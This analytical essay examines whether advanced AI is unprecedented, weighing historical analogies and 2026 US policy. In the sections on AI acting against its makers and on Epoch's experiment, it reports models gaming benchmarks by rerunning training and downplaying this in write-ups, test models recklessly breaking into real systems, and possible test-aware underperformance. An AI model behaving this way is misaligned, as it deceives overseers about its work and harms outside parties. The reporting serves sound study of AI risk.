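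In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers have usually made technologies safe by learning from failures, but that nobody could learn from the failure of a system powerful enough to overpower humanity. Critics answer that weaker systems will fail first and that engineers can learn from those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those lessons would carry over, because a system that cannot overpower anyone gives little evidence of what it would do if it could. The disagreement is hard to settle in advance, since the decisive test would expose humanity to a system that could overpower it.

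People who say advanced AI has no precedent still use analogies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's future with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. The comparison shows that intelligence can bring power over others, but gorillas, unlike AI developers, did not design the more intelligent species or choose how to train it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a milder version of this view. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but he also criticised some earlier warnings as "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he thought it plausible that AI would seize power itself, help autocrats repress people or help individuals make biological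 weapons. Only the first danger requires AI to have goals of its own.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" as a description of its current state, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

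Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that inventing new AI methods faster, such as large language models, does little to speed up the development of products, decisions to use them, or their spread through the economy. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work.

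The weak point in this argument is that AI companies also use AI. They can have their models write code and run experiments without waiting for hospitals or factories to adapt. If the most important early use of AI is to make better AI, slow adoption elsewhere will not hold back AI development. Slow adoption would still delay many effects on jobs and productivity, but a company could lose control of a model long before the rest of the economy adopted it.

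The prediction is also not enough to support the recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, but anyone deciding on precautions also needs to know how likely the worst outcomes are. They argue separately for restraint on the ground that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

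In July 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI taking over AI research within a few years, published a long reply that called AI "profoundly abnormal". That November the two sides wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do roughly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that secretly trying to automate AI research would be dangerous. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon such systems will arrive, a forecasting question that defining "normal" can't settle.

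### A familiar kind of problem

Some scholars accept that AI will be hard to govern but think the difficulty is an old one. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans described large AI models as "cultural and social technologies", like print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use what others know. A market compresses the knowledge of millions of buyers and sellers into a price, and a bureaucracy summarizes a person's life in a file. Both have caused great harm that nobody intended, and governments have spent centuries creating courts, bank supervisors and rights of appeal to limit it.

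On this view, AI's unpredictability is no reason to start from scratch. The comparison with markets works better for a model that answers questions from human writing than for a system that carries out long tasks by itself. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because societies took a long time to learn to control markets and still have financial crises.

The British scholar David Collingridge described another general difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is entrenched and hard to change. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), cites this dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported only laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. He therefore used a pattern seen in older technologies to decide what to do about one he considers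 exceptionally powerful.

### Several comparisons at once

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four earlier technologies and concludes that none is a complete model. Which one is useful depends on the kind of AI.

| Earlier technology | What shaped its governance | Kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|
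| Nuclear technology | Governments agreed that it was dangerous and could track physical materials | Costly systems that could do broad harm and need hardware that inspectors can monitor |
| Internet | Its developers shared a culture of openness and saw no overt risk to human safety | Systems that pose minimal risk |
| Genetic engineering | A small research community agreed on the risks in the 1970s | Systems that many people can build or use but that may be very dangerous |
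| Encryption | The government could not stop knowledge and software from spreading | Vermeer advises caution about copying this model |

This makes sense if officials can tell the kinds apart, a condition Vermeer also sets. They may be unable to do so for general-purpose models, because the same model can draft a letter and find a security hole in a bank's software. A government would then have to regulate the model according to its most dangerous use, or regulate the uses separately and accept that it may miss some.

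*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* gives a legal reason to avoid relying on one comparison. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, which makes copying look obvious. Some of their opponents compared training to an inspector taking every possible measurement of an artwork, which suggests there may be no infringement. Treating AI as a product has a different drawback, because product rules may not cover dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.

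The historians' essay in Issues in Science and Technology compares facial recognition with the polygraph, which spread among employers while courts kept it out of trials. An American standards agency tested nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms and found that the accuracy of almost all of them varied greatly between demographic groups. False matches were a hundred times more common for Black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe. Police forces can buy such software without meeting any standard, and several Black men have been wrongly arrested. People who compare AI only to a bomb are unlikely to look for this problem.

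Using many comparisons lets people choose whichever one suits them. Relying on the closest of several cases, as in the experiments on forecasting conflicts, partly solves this problem. But few people who compare AI with other things rate how similar their cases are, and the closest case for a general-purpose technology may differ from one question to the next.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

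AI is most often compared with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The works cover the first years of the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

The philosopher Toby Ord rejects plans to put off most AI safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system. Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were built, so Ord expects rivals in AI to stay close behind the leader and leave it little time for safety research at the end.

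Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues adapt the idea of nuclear deterrence to AI strategy. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power would hold back from building superintelligence because the others could sabotage its attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while this scheme requires a government to detect a rival's project in time and disable it without starting a war.

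Many researchers look to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants, as a model for AI institutions. Advanced AI chips seem to offer something to inspect, as uranium does, because few companies can make them. Some who make this comparison also explain its limits. Chips are not radioactive, so they would be harder for inspectors to detect. And once somebody releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy and run it without repeating the expensive training. Mauricio Baker thinks governments could still make verification no harder than what they have handled with nuclear weapons, if they focus on chips and develop the methods early.

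The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic. They recommend that developers show in advance that certain risks fall below a set threshold, that an outside body audit them, and that everyone report accidents and near misses. One suggests adapting nuclear liability law. This would need care, because a liability cap like the one Congress gave reactor owners in 1957 would spare AI companies part of the cost of any disaster they caused.

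Critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology list many differences. AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face a common danger. Hatz replies that, despite these differences, a comparison can supply concepts, warn against measures that would not work, and make radical proposals easier to discuss. This reply is convincing for warnings but less convincing as a general defence, because a comparison that teaches something whether or not it fits is hard to prove wrong. Hatz also selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so the sample leaves out most people who thought the exercise pointless.

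In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons has misdirected American policy. One neglected similarity is how much power individuals hold. An American president can launch nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, a power that worries most Americans in polls and that some members of Congress want to limit. The heads of AI companies likewise decide on their own whether to release models that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Gibbons finds the comparison useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving individuals so much responsibility. But it is misleading about how the harm would happen, because a missile kills directly, while a released model does most of its damage through people who later misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of a public release.

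Gibbons also criticises talk of a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended such a programme to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The original project is a poor argument for racing. Its scientists began work because they feared a German bomb, but the project continued even after American investigators had learned, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one.

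### What governments did in 2026

Governments have mostly relied on existing law or familiar kinds of rules to govern advanced AI, while the boldest proposals depend on the claim that the technology has no precedent.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order of 2 June | In force, though officials had not published the framework by mid-October | Voluntary cooperation, existing criminal law and a mild novelty claim |
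| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Imposed on 12 June and withdrawn within three weeks | Existing trade law |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Investigation under way | Existing consumer law |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | California's in force; the others start in January 2027 | New statutes built largely from familiar rules |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | A comparison with aircraft, and a claim that AI can speed up its own development |
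| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | A claim that superintelligence would be new in kind |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill before Congress | The same claim |

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* mentions "new national security considerations" but makes no larger claim about novelty. Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Trump also told prosecutors to prioritize enforcing existing laws against identity fraud, computer break-ins and wire fraud when criminals use AI.

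Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May, and PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the delay to his concern that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Lawfare reports that calls from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders helped stop the ceremony. Some opponents feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Just Security adds that he could not lawfully have required licences unless a statute authorised it.

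Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department identified a statute it could rely on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter telling Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

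The department had probably relied on export rules made under a 2018 law. These treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Officials can also impose a licence requirement at once by writing to a single company, and had already done so to block sales of advanced chips to China. The rules are harder to apply to a model, because customers send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive answers, so the weights never leave the company, and officials had not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. The category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden administration rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, as the Harvard Law Review points out.

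The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the model's safeguards and make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Commerce withdrew the controls after reassessing the risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

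Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the action against Anthropic an unprecedented use of the export laws. Officials took the most forceful government action of the year by using an old law in a new way, so they didn't need to claim that AI itself was unprecedented.

US restrictions on exports of strong encryption in the 1990s are a partial precedent. Activists got around them by publishing the code in printed books. Vermeer concludes that the controls failed to stop the software from spreading and put national security in conflict with economic strength. Anthropic's models were easier to control because they ran on the company's own computers. Encryption is a closer match for open models, which anyone can download. The government's framework does not restrict those models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means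 for China* (2026). Foreign customers who lose access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one.

The letter also made the rest of the system look less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that government pressure had led it to release GPT-5.6 only to customers that officials had vetted. It objected to this becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The administration had still not published its framework by 13 October. Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered.

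The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on a still older power, the authority over unfair or deceptive business practices that Congress gave it in 1938. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. If a company told customers that its model was safer than it was, the FTC would not need a theory of artificial intelligence to act, much as New Mexico did not need a theory of the internet to sue Meta. But deception law covers only what companies tell people, so it might not reach a company that honestly described a dangerous model.

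The states did write new laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Airlines, banks and nuclear plants already follow rules of these kinds, and Three Mile Island's operators lacked incident reports. California's law has a less traditional trigger. It applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so it depends partly on how developers made the product, as Europe's law on modified crops does. Dangerous models could fall outside the law if developers used training methods that need less computing power.

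### Proposals that depend on novelty

In his June essay Amodei wrote that the best current analogy for AI was "cars, airplanes, or drugs". He proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. He added that AI might soon look more like nuclear material, which would call for stricter rules. He also wrote that AI was likely to present problems "that we have no prior experience in handling". Both claims can be true if earlier technologies are a precedent for how to test AI but some of its dangers are new. In that case, tests designed for known dangers could miss the new ones.

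By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole field should slow down, because AI had advanced so fast since about the summer that safety work needed time to catch up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that evaluators work inside the companies, that the government be able to block risky training, and that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators have a precedent in the resident government inspectors at American nuclear plants. The waiting period has no counterpart in aviation, because a new airliner does not speed up the design of its successor. The case for it depends on whether the claim about recursive self-improvement is right.

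On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, they suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

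Capping a measurable quantity is an old method, though the danger it was meant to address here may be new. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of battleships, and navies competed to build the largest cruisers it allowed. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected to perplexity as a measure on similar grounds on 4 December, arguing that companies could easily game it and would shift their effort to kinds of training it captures poorly.

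Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, introducing a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. If superintelligence could escape human control permanently, a ban in advance might be the only rule that works. How much the bill would restrict depends on its definition of a precursor, and the magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, argued that it would criminalise AI systems people already use.

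### Who gains from each claim

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of competitors. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The charge has some basis. Audits cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one, and a slower race favours whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Rivals may see the plan the way the Soviet Union saw Baruch's, as a request to stop while someone else was ahead.

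Amodei had mentioned the same accusation in September and answered that Anthropic had tried to put prudence before profit. Better evidence than his word is that he was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he had a company to protect, and that the rules he proposes would bind Anthropic too. The state laws he supported apply mainly to the largest developers, which weakens the claim that they are designed to crush small ones. None of this rules out self-interest, since a sincere warning can also be profitable. Karpf's answer is that there should be strong rules but the companies should not write them.

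Amodei also cites novelty when he asks for less regulation. In June he wrote that drug regulators would be unable to handle the large number of treatments that AI would help discover, and suggested that they prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and parts of some trials. His reasons differ in the two cases, but AI companies and their customers would profit if regulators approved those drugs sooner.

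The opposite claim, that AI is nothing new, is just as useful to people who want no rules. If existing law is enough, companies can keep releasing models without anyone's approval while courts slowly work out what that law requires. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI generally gain from fewer restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can be used this way too, although they recommend a good deal of government action.

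Officials have interests too. The nuclear comparison makes AI look like a matter for security agencies, and Trump's order gave the central decision to the National Security Agency, although a civilian standards office had run most of the government's earlier tests. Deciding case by case also lets officials treat companies differently. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes this pattern as intervention without clear rules. In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Days later the government blocked his company's models, and Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to apply similar controls to similarly capable models from other companies.

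## Testing the claim about AI part by part

The claim that AI is unprecedented can mean at least five things: that AI is improving faster than any earlier technology, that it can improve itself, that it may act against its makers' intentions, that anyone can copy it cheaply, or that even its builders do not understand it. Each of these claims has its own closest precedent, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

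### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, defined as the time human testers need to finish them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the leading models, an eightfold increase every year. The number of transistors on a computer chip, the usual example of rapid progress, doubled about every two years.

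Genome sequencing is a closer match. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 in late 2011, halving roughly every five months. Over the next four years it fell only about sixfold. So at least one earlier technology improved almost this fast by its own measure, and then slowed abruptly. But sequencing does one job, while the same AI model can write software, draft a contract and look for security holes. The price of sequencing and the length of tasks AI can complete are also different quantities, so nobody can say exactly which technology improved faster.

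METR's measure works better for some jobs than others. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for correct answers, which is easiest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check them. When METR added more open-ended work in November 2026, the models did worse. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as getting harder to measure. One reason is that METR now has to estimate how long people would take to do the longest tasks.

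The research group Epoch AI has found the same unevenness. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic level. But when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, it concluded that the models could not yet replace the staff.

Revenue is a rougher measure, but it reflects what customers will pay for. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and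 Anthropic ten times. Suppose one company earns $90 and grows 3.5 times a year, while another earns $10 and grows ten times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

The claim about speed is therefore partly right. AI is improving very fast on tasks with checkable answers, and that is enough to cause trouble for legislators. If the four-month doubling continued, a law that took two years to pass would apply to models that could finish tasks 64 times as long as models could when drafting began.

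### AI that helps to build AI

The Decoder, a technology news site, defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing its own successor without human help. In June 2026 Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but partial versions exist. For example, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague instruction. It is harder to establish whether such work speeds up the whole field, and the best evidence from 2026 is mixed.

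The strongest evidence for a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR's central measurement comes from an index combining many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

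That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

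An earlier calculation by METR (2026) started from the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produced, which had risen eightfold. Research output would rise by less than that, because researchers also choose questions and interpret results. A standard economic formula allows for this by raising the increase in code to the power of the share of working time spent coding. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, their output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as useful per line as the old. If it were only half as useful, the factor would be 4^0.5, or 2. Even researchers who get twice as much done may have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

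The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version added that it might have, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Cotra reports,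 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report published in October. The report found that AI had automated some parts of AI research and development, but it found no significant acceleration overall. The news site Decrypt reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of changes to the company's code. Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that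 Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people.

Both of these statements from Google could be true, even though they sound contradictory. AI may do a growing share of the research while the research gets harder, so the pace stays the same. Google may also have sped up after it finished the October report, since it released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But these releases are weak evidence of faster research, because a company can produce several models from one advance.

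*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch tested whether models could make a discovery. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model, and gave each of them 3,000 hours on specialised chips. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's best attempt achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after Epoch allowed for how much the attempt slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

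Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups concealed or downplayed this. Two newer models still failed to match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. Epoch tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models would have done far worse a year earlier. The result is still good evidence that, in the summer of 2026, models could speed up research but not do all of it. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a team can work twice as fast while people still choose what to try.

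### "No earlier technology could improve itself"

This claim is too vague to test as it stands. If it means that AI is the first technology used to make better versions of itself, it is false. Toolmakers have used lathes to make more accurate lathes since the eighteenth century, and engineers have used computers to design faster computers since the 1960s. If it means that AI can design its successor with no human help, no earlier technology could do that, but AI cannot yet do it either.

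A testable version of the claim would be "Between 2026 and 2029, AI's help will make AI research faster every year, even if staff and computing power grow no faster than before, and no earlier technology did this to its own development for three years running." The first half is a forecast, and the second is a claim about history. Chip design is probably the best comparison, and a page in the style of Neustadt and May would look like this.

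| Similar | Different |
|---|---|
| Each generation helps people design the next | Design software follows steps that engineers lay down, while AI models can also propose and run experiments |
| Improvements get harder to find as people use up the easy ones | A company can put thousands of copies of a model to work without training new staff |
| Progress needs things the tool cannot supply by itself, such as factories and electricity | An improvement in software can spread without a new factory |

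The record of chips gives some reason for doubt. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, estimated that doubling the density of a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Much better computers did help designers, but the growing difficulty of the work cancelled out this feedback, and progress stayed at about the same exponential rate.

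Whether the forecast about AI comes true depends on the same two forces. If each generation of models takes *d* times as much research as the last, and AI makes researchers *s* times faster from one generation to the next, the time between generations is multiplied by *d/s*. If *d* is 1.2 and *s* is 1.5, the ratio is 0.8, so a generation that takes 12 months is followed by generations that take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If the ratio stayed at 0.8, an endless series of generations would fit into five years, since 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, though shortages of chips or power would intervene long before that. If *d* is 1.5 and *s* is 1.2, the ratio is 1.25 and each generation takes longer than the last, even though AI is still making researchers faster.

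One measurement of a doubled pace cannot show whether the gain is a single step up, like that from a good new tool, or an early point on a steepening curve. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the acceleration compounds. To check whether the acceleration itself is growing, METR or a similar organization would need to repeat the assessment at several companies every year, allowing for changes in staff and computing power.

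A measured pace of three or four times the old one in late 2027, and a higher one in 2028, would strongly support the claim. So would models that matched several recent human inventions they had never seen. If the pace stayed near twice the old one, AI would look more like chip design software. If it fell back towards the old pace, the 2026 result would probably have been a quirk of the benchmarks. The evidence so far favours a real speed-up at at least one company, but does not show that it is compounding. The historical half of the claim looks safer, because no earlier tool could take over so much of the research that produces it, but that difference matters only if the forecast is right.

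### Systems that act against their makers' intentions

Machines have long done things their makers did not want. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to spread quietly between computers on the internet. It copied itself much faster than he intended and disabled about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the network. But the program did only what Morris had written. Nobody writes the behaviour of a modern AI model line by line, so when one does something unwanted, there may be no faulty instruction to find.

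Employees who cheat to meet a target are a closer precedent in this respect. Under pressure to sell, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The models in Epoch's experiment similarly repeated runs to raise their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of a model that scored well by chance. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI admits in its documentation that its model sometimes cheats. The comparison with employees fails on deterrence, because a model does not fear dismissal or prosecution as a bank clerk does. A model's bad habits can also appear everywhere it is used at once, while one clerk's do not immediately spread to every branch.

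The most serious recent evidence is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they did. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*.

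People are clearly partly to blame, because they asked the models to attack something and left them able to reach a real company's network. That does not excuse the models' behaviour, since a competent human tester who saw signs that the network belonged to a real company would normally stop and ask.

Whether these incidents were precursors depends on which larger failure we mean. They are good precursors of an AI agent doing serious damage because it was careless about the limits of its task. The same sequence of events could have hurt people if it had involved a hospital's computers. The incidents are much weaker evidence about a system that deliberately hides its aims and seizes power, because the models hid nothing. We also can't judge how common such incidents are without knowing the number of tests, since four in 100 would be alarming but four in a million would suggest a rare fault.

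AI incidents also differ from the one at Davis-Besse, the near miss that preceded Three Mile Island. Those two reactors were almost identical, so a valve that stuck in one was likely to stick in the other, whereas the next AI model will be more capable than the last and may fail differently. This is the serious part of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to learning from small failures, but developers can still learn from the incidents. A configuration mistake doesn't depend on which model is running, so other companies can check for it as soon as they hear of it. In 1988 the American defence department responded to Morris's program within weeks by funding a centre to coordinate responses to computer break-ins. METR has now published an independent investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so other developers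 have more than a company's own account to learn from.

### Easy copying

The claim that AI is unusually easy to copy is the weakest of the five, because people have copied software, music and films at almost no cost for decades. A released model is a large file that its developer cannot recall. In one way AI is harder to copy than a song, because running many copies of a large model takes expensive chips.

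AI models differ from music in how much a copy can do and in how soon rivals catch up without stealing anything. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A company that keeps a dangerous model private may therefore gain only about half a year before something similar is freely available, whereas the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Half a year is long enough to fix many of the security holes the private model can find, but not to pass most laws.

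Models that stay on their developer's computers, by contrast, are among the easiest products in history to recall. Anthropic switched off two of its models for all customers within hours in June 2026, whereas the companies that tested engineered bentgrass in Oregon have never removed all of it. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy of a hosted model at once, but a fault it has not noticed remains in all of them.

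### Builders who do not understand what they build

Engineers and doctors have often relied on things they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the British pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of heat engines in 1824. When people lacked an explanation, they relied on trials, which have worked fairly well for drugs.

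Trials are less reliable for AI than for drugs for two reasons. Evidence about aspirin accumulates because it is the same substance it was in 1899, but companies replace their AI models every few months. A model might also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. Google's October report includes a section on whether Gemini 4 Argon recognised tests and deliberately did worse on them. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a good result is weaker evidence than it would be for a drug.

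Researchers have one advantage over Vane's predecessors in that they can read much of what a model writes while it works. Epoch used such transcripts to establish that both models knew their reruns would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye could not tell how far the reruns reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. METR reports a similar difficulty at a larger scale, because much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Limited understanding is therefore an old problem, but the usual remedy works less well for AI.

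### What forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI. They also answered short-term questions, and in 2025 the institute checked their answers to the ones that had been resolved.

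Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
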